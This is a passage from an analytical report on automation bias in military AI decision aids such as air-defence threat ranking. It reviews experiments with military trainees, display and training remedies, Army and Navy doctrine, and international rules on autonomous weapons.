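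The Australian Army funded an experiment on a simpler aid, software that adds labels such as "person" or "vehicle" to video. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each played a gunner operating a weapon by remote control to protect colleagues 500 metres away. In 12 clips of about 20 seconds, a stranger appeared with a weapon, a camera or a phone, and the trainee decided whether to shoot. The rules allowed trainees to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. The labels were correct, wrong or absent.

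In the first round, with 54 trainees, the labels had no significant effect. The researchers suspected that the pictures were too clear for anyone to need help, so they darkened and blurred them for another 27 trainees. Accuracy fell, but the labels still made no significant difference:

| Label | Correct decisions, clear clips | Correct decisions, blurred clips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 78.6% | 69.4% |
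| None | 78.2% | 66.7% |
| Wrong | 75.9% | 72.2% |

The blurred round produced only about 108 decisions for each kind of label, so chance could move the difference between two kinds by about 12 percentage points either way. In the clear round, the margin was about 8 points. An effect as large as the one at West Point, where cadets followed roughly 8% of wrong recommendations, could have gone undetected. When trainees saw a wrong label on a blurred clip, 45% said it had affected their decision negatively and 22% said positively.

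Many trainees said they stopped trusting the labels once they saw a mistake. This resembles the algorithm aversion that Dietvorst and colleagues found with forecasts, but half of the labels were wrong, so ignoring them was a good policy. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues point out in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* that the briefing had also warned that the labels could be wrong. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest that later experiments use an aid that is right 80% of the time. That would be a fairer test of aversion, since ignoring the aid would usually be a mistake.

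Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude that the trainees hesitated to shoot. They base this on the clear clips, in which decisions to hold fire were right 96% of the time and decisions to shoot only 69%. But those percentages seem to describe how often each choice was correct, and the statistical model suggests that the trainees were too ready to shoot. For a stranger in military clothing with a wrong label, it predicts a correct decision 94% of the time if the object is a rifle, but 32% if it is a camera. The camera had an unusual shape, and most trainees apparently took it for a weapon and fired.

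### Whether the results apply to incoming threats

None of these participants faced a missile that might hit them, and combat stress could make people rely on the computer more or less. A frightened operator might accept its answer too quickly, or might cling to a first impression, as some of the *Vincennes* crew did. The experiments also differ from threat ranking in more specific ways, most of which made automation bias less likely to appear.

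In the aircraft task, people committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an officer usually sees a ranked list before examining the tracks. Earlier experiments suggest that people resist advice more once they have formed an opinion, so the task made deference less likely. Showing the AI's answer together with the picture would be closer to conditions in an operations room.

The aids in the American and Australian studies were also far less accurate than any a military force would want to use. Each Australian trainee saw about eight labels, of which about four were wrong. With an aid that is right 98% of the time, an operator has an 85% chance of seeing no mistakes in eight cases. In earlier laboratory studies, complacency developed after long runs of correct advice. The West Point experiment took a median of 12 minutes, which is too short to reproduce such runs.

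Participants in these experiments had no competing task, whereas the worst lapses in the older studies came when people had one. The aircraft task created time pressure by allowing 7 or 10 seconds, but some of the Australian trainees found their clips slow and felt no urgency.

Participants could also check the evidence easily. A cadet could compare a wing with a guide, and a gunner could look at what a stranger was holding. An officer usually cannot see a distant aircraft, and its threat score is much harder to check. If people resist bad advice because they trust their own eyes, as Dobos and colleagues suggest, they are much less protected from it when the screen shows only a symbol and a number.

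The consequences of inaction also differ. An officer who declines to approve a strike on a building can often reconsider the next day, but an officer who ignores a missile may lose the ship. The reluctance found in the Israeli study might therefore disappear, or even reverse, when the recommendation is to fire in self-defence. There is a hint of this in the Australian task, where the trainees were protecting colleagues and their most common mistake was to shoot someone who was holding a camera.

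The cadets' result is still relevant to air defence in one respect, because it shows that a group of future officers can follow wrong advice much less often than civilians of the same age. The rates in public surveys are therefore a poor guide to what a trained crew would do. An experiment on air defence operators with realistic tracks, a reliable aid and a few planted errors would be a much better guide, but none of these four studies ran one.

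### Over-trust or under-use

Some analysts regard over-trust as the main danger. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from a US advocacy group, argues that automation bias, short decision times and machine speed turn human supervision into "rubber-stamping". CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* (2026), from a Canadian think tank, asks governments to consider how AI affects what commanders see and how quickly they act. Both focus on working conditions more than personality. A cautious officer who could judge a recommendation in two minutes may have no real choice but to accept it when given only five seconds.

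The opposing view is that the danger of over-trust is treated as an established fact because writers have repeated it so often. Shereshevsky argues that legal and ethical scholars assume soldiers will defer to AI and overlook research showing reluctance when stakes are high. Dobos and colleagues add that optimists and pessimists both assume soldiers will pay attention to the software, although they seemed not to in the Australian experiment. Kahn and colleagues argue that aversion to AI could be as harmful as automation bias, but their example, *Vincennes*, does not fit because Aegis had not identified the aircraft as an airliner.

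Evidence from the field is disputed. According to early reports, operators of Lavender, an Israeli system that searches data on suspected combatants, had only seconds to decide on a strike. Kahn and colleagues think this account is probably incorrect and write that the system's use reflected the levels of confidence that commanders had accepted. If so, a wrong strike might mean that commanders had set the threshold too low, even if every operator followed the rules. An experiment on individual operators cannot detect this over-trust, because commanders decide to rely on the system before operators use it.

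The experiments show that military personnel do not always defer to AI. They are much weaker evidence that under-use is a bigger problem than over-reliance, because two of the studies gave people aids that deserved little trust and the Israeli one compared trust in AI with trust in people. Shereshevsky calls the Israeli result "a single study with clear limitations" and wants research into the conditions that increase or reduce reliance. The volume of advice may be one such condition. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human process that finds 100 targets a year and an AI system that produces 50 a day. People who carefully consider a single hypothetical strike in a survey may be less careful when they have to review 50 targets in a day.

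Counting how often people accept or reject the software's advice also doesn't measure how the software influences them before they decide. Talbert (2026) warns in *The Triage Trap* that AI can determine which options reach a commander. In the West Point task, every participant looked at every aircraft, but an officer with a ranked list of forty tracks may have time to examine only the top five. That officer could reject the software's advice on all five and still depend on it completely for the other thirty-five.

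## Displays, training and rules meant to prevent over-reliance

Officers who are sceptical of the software still cannot correct errors in tracks they never open, so preventing over-reliance takes more than telling them to be careful. Designers have changed what the screen shows, psychologists have tried reminders, adding a second crew member and practice with faulty aids, and governments have argued over rules. Few of the tests involved air defence crews, and some remedies that seemed sensible had no measurable effect.

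### Dimming the less threatening tracks

A display can keep every track on the map but make the less dangerous ones fainter. St. John, Smallman and colleagues (2005), in *Heuristic automation for decluttering tactical displays*, tested this with 27 experienced US Navy users in a realistic simulation of naval air defence. An algorithm continuously reassessed the aircraft and dimmed the symbols of the less threatening ones. Users' responses to threatening aircraft were 25% timelier than with an ordinary display, and the benefit was especially large for threats away from the centre. All but two users preferred the dimmed display.

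People using the dimming display spot-checked the algorithm's assessments instead of simply accepting them, and dimming had very little effect on which aircraft they judged to be significant threats. The display therefore saved time while leaving the judgement to them, perhaps because a faint symbol steers attention without recommending an action. Similarly, in Rovira's command-and-control experiment, organised information did less harm than a recommendation when the software was wrong.

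The main risk is that the algorithm dims the track of a real attacker. Suppose it has dimmed 30 tracks, one of them hostile, and an officer opens six of the 30 each minute. The officer has a one in five chance of finding the attacker in the first minute and could need up to five minutes. An average gain in speed is weak evidence about how officers perform in this case. To measure that, an experimenter would have to dim some attackers on purpose.

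### Showing how sure the software is

A confidence figure can help people choose when to follow an aid. Suppose an aid is right about 80% of tracks and its user, working alone, is right about 75%. With no other information, the user does best to follow the aid every time. Now suppose the screen marks half of the recommendations as 95% certain and the other half as 65% certain, and both figures are accurate. If the user follows the first half and judges the other half without the aid, still with 75% accuracy, 85% of the decisions will be right. But if the recommendations marked 95% are really right only 70% of the time, the same approach gets 72.5% right, which is worse than ignoring the aid.

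Accurate confidence figures are easier to produce for an object's identity than for an enemy's intent. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph, points out that when software identifies a tank, people can check the sensor data to confirm whether it was right, but assessments of intent may stay in dispute even after the event. Pfaff wants designers to make uncertainty visible, but a percentage for intent would have little record of past accuracy to support it. A display might do better to give a percentage for a track's identity and list the behaviour that suggests intent.

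Confidence figures help only if people use them well. In McCarley's experiments, participants disregarded much of an aid's good advice even though it reported its certainty. Michael Hay, an Army research psychologist, wrote for the Modern War Institute that the Army still needs experiments on how confidence scores, ranked lists and colour codes influence soldiers' decisions.

### Why an explanation can increase misplaced trust

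If a ship's IFF receiver fails, the software might rank a friendly jet as the top threat and give the explanation "no IFF reply, fast, heading for the carrier". All three statements are true, but the software has already used them to rank the jet, so they are not additional evidence that the ranking is right.

An explanation helps people detect errors only if it tends to look different when the advice is wrong. In an invented example, the advice is right 80% of the time, and 95% of explanations for right advice look convincing. The value of reading them depends on how many explanations for wrong advice look convincing too:

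| Explanations for wrong advice that look convincing | Chance the advice is right, if convincing | Chance the advice is right, if unconvincing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 81% | 67% |
| 50% | 88% | 29% |

In the first row, a convincing explanation should barely change the officer's mind. If it makes the officer nearly certain, it has increased trust without good reason. In the second row, an unconvincing explanation is a strong warning.

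In an experiment with clinicians, accurate AI improved diagnoses modestly, while biased AI worsened them by about three times as much. Even with explanations added to the biased AI, clinicians were 9.1 percentage points less accurate than with no AI. Asking users may not reveal whether explanations help. In another experiment, people said they relied more on advice that came with better explanations, but their choices showed no such increase. Explanations did, however, lead the Israeli personnel in the targeting experiments to evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully.

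The Navy's 1990s prototype took a more promising approach by listing evidence both for and against a threat rating. A display could also give the source and age of each cue. For example, it could note that nobody has confirmed in the past two hours that the IFF receiver is working. This would give an officer a reason for doubt that a justification of the ranking would leave out.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

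An officer can also judge a track before seeing how the software ranks it. People who already have an opinion resist both good and bad advice, so this procedure suits software that is not much better than its user. In Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft task, every participant judged the aircraft first, so the study could not show how much the order matters.

The procedure is also slow. Judging forty tracks at ten seconds each takes almost seven minutes. Officers could save time by judging only the top five, plus a few picked at random from further down the list to test the ranking.

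### A second person who checks

In theory, a second checker helps a great deal. If each of two people catches 60% of an aid's errors, and their lapses are independent, together they catch

1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 84%.

*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) tested whether people check an automated system less when they share the task with a partner. Participants cross-checked the system alongside other tasks, either alone or with a partner. Partners who expected only a team evaluation made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and even their combined performance was no better than one person's. Partners who expected feedback on their individual performance checked about as well as people working alone, and their combined performance was better than one person's.

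Reduced effort may not fully explain why a pair would do no better than one person. If working in a pair cut each person's detection rate from 60% to 45%, the two would still catch about 70% of failures between them, provided their misses were independent. For the same proportional drop to cancel the benefit of a second person, either people working alone must already catch nearly nine in ten failures, or the partners must tend to miss the same ones.

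Individual feedback can restore effort, but it cannot give two people independent information. Two officers who read the same faulty IFF display on *Gettysburg* in 2024 would have made the same mistake however hard they worked. A useful second checker needs a different source, such as a radio call to the carrier, and a small crew may have no spare person or channel.

Automation can also reduce conversation within a crew. Hay notes that in NASA's flight-deck experiments, crews with an automated checklist talked less before deciding than crews with a paper one. A commander who wants a second opinion may therefore have to require a colleague to state one aloud.

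### Reminders and orders to verify

Skitka's experiment on one-person and two-person crews also tested two simple remedies. Half of the crews saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid. Separately, some crews learned that they could check the instructions, some learned that they must, and some also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them.

The reminder made no measurable difference. Neither did the order to verify, although the crews who received it followed slightly fewer wrong instructions:

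| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
| --- | --- |
| Told they could verify | 3.84 |
| Told they must verify | 3.31 |
| Told they must verify, and taught about the errors | 2.59 |

Teaching people about the errors reduced commission errors by about a third compared with ordinary training. That is a good result for a short briefing, but these crews still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. None of the measures reduced omission errors. When the aid gives no instruction, people have nothing to verify and must keep scanning to catch what it missed.

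A reminder that appears every time carries no information about when the aid is likely to be wrong. After a dozen correct instructions marked "Verify", users may barely notice the word.

### Warnings that a sensor has failed

An alert about a degraded sensor is more informative because it identifies evidence that people should discount, such as a track's failure to reply when the IFF equipment is broken.

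The US Navy has long known about this problem. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) quotes a 1991 Navy training manual that warned sailors that IFF equipment might well be malfunctioning. The manual advised them to get as many air units as possible to look at a contact that gave no reply. But if time was short and no correct reply came, they "must assume that the contact is an enemy". In an emergency, therefore, nobody had time to act on the warning. An automatic alert could come earlier, and the software could also remove the IFF cue from its ranking.

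Crews can test IFF by querying aircraft they already know to be friendly, but this may miss an intermittent fault. If the fault blocks one reply in ten, a test that queries ten friendly aircraft once each will miss it about 35% of the time.

Too many alerts can be as bad as too few. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita describe the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, when a flurry of warnings made it extremely hard for the pilots to recognise that the aircraft had stalled. Drivers can also ignore warnings, as in the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, where the driver had disregarded several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 and added more alerts through a software update. Four months later, regulators opened an investigation that covered the update. For a watch team, a mark beside each affected track may be more useful than another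 alarm in a noisy room.

### Practising with an aid that fails

Seeing software fail makes the risk more concrete than a warning does. In a simulation of an industrial plant, 24 people used an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. Those who had experienced rare failures of the aid during training checked its later advice more thoroughly. The people who checked least were the most likely to follow a wrong diagnosis, though some of them never did. Extra checking should therefore reduce commission errors but may not eliminate them.

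Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested a different kind of failure, also with 24 people. During training, some participants experienced faults for which the aid gave no alarm, while others were only told that it might fail. Experiencing the missed alarms reduced omission errors and made people less complacent about the alarm, but it did not change their trust in the aid's diagnoses or their commission errors.

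People seem to learn to distrust the particular function they have seen fail. An air defence drill would therefore need to plant both kinds of error, for example by leaving an attacker off the threat list and putting an airliner at the top. Both samples were small and neither task was military, so it is uncertain how much a watch team would benefit.

Instructors would have to plant the errors, because a good aid makes too few on its own. If an aid is wrong on 2% of tracks, a crew would need to see about 150 tracks to have a 95% chance of encountering at least one mistake. But if instructors plant an error in every tenth track, crews may conclude that the aid is wrong five times as often as it really is and start rejecting good advice. Telling them the true error rate should help, as it did for the soldiers in the infantry identification experiment.

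Training also goes out of date when the system changes. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita recommend that organisations consider requalifying users after system changes, and cite the two Boeing 737 Max crashes that followed the introduction of software that pilots had been told too little about. A machine-learned threat ranking may change each time the model is retrained, so a crew trained on an earlier version could be unprepared for the current version's mistakes.

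*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes, more pessimistically, that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. These experiments reduced some errors and left others, so they conflict with that conclusion less than they seem to. Hay wants the Army to run its own tests at its combat training centres, for instance by comparing rested units with sleep-deprived ones.

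### Holding people accountable

People might check an automated aid's advice more if they expect to answer for the result. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a simulated combat identification task with 52 students. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more mistakes than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared among students the experimenters held accountable.

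Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that, unlike with students, imposing accountability on professional pilots had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of experimental condition, checked more and made fewer errors. A sense of responsibility may make people careful, or careful people may be more likely to say they feel responsible. Professional pilots presumably also have some accountability before the experiment starts, so an experimenter can add less than with students.

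Accountability can even encourage over-reliance. Hay argues that a commander who follows their own judgement and gets it wrong may look reckless, while one who followed the AI can say they used the most advanced tool available. An armed force that punishes only bad outcomes may therefore teach officers to follow the software because that choice is easier to defend. Reviewing whether officers checked what evidence they could in the time available would give them a better incentive, but it would require good records and investigators who accept that a careful decision can still end badly.

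### The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis

Organisations also shape reliance through their standing orders, staffing and training. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, who wrote for a Georgetown University research centre, compare the US Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis. The two systems offer much the same choices:

| What the computer does | Aegis | Patriot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assigns identities to tracks | Identification doctrine | Automatic identification mode |
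| Picks out threats for people to engage | Auto SM doctrine | Semi-automatic engagement mode |
| Fires unless a person stops it | Auto-Special doctrine | Automatic engagement mode |

According to the comparison, the Army made automatic engagement the default in its 2002 guidance and trained crews with rote drills. The Navy assigned several qualified sailors to identify a track, which they could do by hand even when the ship's system was in an automatic mode. The Navy's 1991 manual made the people on watch responsible. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita conclude that the Army built in a bias towards the machine, while the Navy built in a bias towards people.

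Different missions could explain much of this. Patriot crews in 2003 mainly had to stop ballistic missiles, which leave very little time to decide, while a cruiser's larger watch team must also handle airliners and friendly jets. The Navy also uses automation when time is short.

The need for a fast defence against ballistic missiles does not fully explain the 2003 Patriot incidents. In some of them, the system was in semi-automatic mode, and a person approved an engagement of a wrongly identified track. The system paused for human consent, but training had taught the crew to agree quickly. The Army could have trained crews differently without slowing that defence.

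The comparison also rests on very few accidents, without counting how many tracks each service's crews handled safely. The 2024 shootdown illustrates one drawback of the Navy's approach, in which people identify tracks and may have incomplete data. To separate the effects of mission from those of organisation, researchers could give Army and Navy crews the same simulated mixture of missiles and returning jets, and have half of each group follow the other service's procedures.

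Commanders can also limit where they use an aid. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) suggest asking what the software is for, whether its training data support its conclusions and how operators understand its output. They advise extra scrutiny of tools that predict human behaviour, and they worry about language models that help with everything from identifying enemy units to sending commands to vehicles. A crew that followed this advice strictly would have to switch off a ranking when an enemy does something new, which may also be when the crew is busiest.

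### What national and international rules require

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, sets the US standard for human involvement as "appropriate levels of human judgment". *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) describes this standard as a deliberate choice. It keeps people responsible without requiring them to operate every function by hand. It doesn't specify how many seconds an officer needs or what evidence the officer must see, so an officer could claim to meet it with either a hurried approval or a careful one.

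Kahn cites two international texts that address automation bias by name. One is the non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. It treats the bias partly as a training problem, with states expected to make sure that people who use or approve military AI understand its limits. The other is the draft, or "rolling text", of a UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons. Both texts draw states' attention to the bias, but neither sets a pass-or-fail test for threat-ranking systems.

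The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and works by consensus. At its review conference in Geneva in November 2026, member states could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). A tally by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, suggests that a large majority wanted binding rules. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to opposition from the United States and Russia.

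The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Russia had refused to accept the word "negotiate", and the instrument's legal status remains unsettled. The expert group will continue drafting until 2028 and recommend whether the text should be legally binding, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

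Even a binding treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover a ranked threat list, because a person still decides whether to fire. Some lawyers argue that decision aids have largely escaped regulation for this reason, although these aids can heavily influence the decision. The definitions are also disputed within the United States. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, and an internal memo set near-term deadlines for it in early December, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

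### Whether speed makes human review meaningless

The law of armed conflict already requires attackers to take feasible precautions, including verifying that a target is military. Legal critics argue that AI can undermine this duty even when a person remains formally in charge. If software produces targets faster than people can examine them, reviewers have too little time to find errors and become more inclined to assume there are none, so their approval no longer works as a precaution.

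One objection to slower review is that it can also kill people, for example if a missile hits a ship while an officer is still checking the missile's label. Kahn adds that human intervention does not always improve the outcome. On US aircraft carriers, F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because manual corrections make a crash more likely. The computer flies the aircraft while the pilots watch closely and remain responsible.

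An invented example shows when each argument is stronger. Suppose a review prevents 60% of shots at friendly aircraft, but the delay lowers the chance of stopping a real missile from 90% to 80%. For every 100 tracks that the software labels as missiles, the results are:

| | Missiles that get through | Friendly aircraft fired on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heavy raid (95 missiles), no review | 9.5 | 5 |
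| Heavy raid, with review | 19 | 2 |
| Quiet day (20 missiles), no review | 2 | 80 |
| Quiet day, with review | 4 | 32 |

In the raid, the review saves three aircraft but lets through 9.5 more missiles, so it is worthwhile only if losing an aircraft is more than about three times as bad as letting a missile through. On the quiet day, it saves 48 aircraft and lets through two more missiles. If the aircraft are airliners and losing one is ten times as bad as letting a missile through, the officer should review the labels in both cases. If they are fighter jets and a missile hit on a carrier would be ten times as bad as losing a jet, the officer should review the labels on the quiet day but not in the raid.

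The legal critics mostly have planned strikes in mind, where there is usually more time and the reply is much weaker. Review need not be hasty even when output is high. US forces reached a rate of 340 targets a day in the 2026 campaign against Iran. Checking each target for half an hour at that rate would take 170 hours of work a day, or about 21 people on eight-hour shifts. Commanders who approve strikes at that pace can decide beforehand whether to provide those people, which makes it harder to argue later that a proper check was not feasible.
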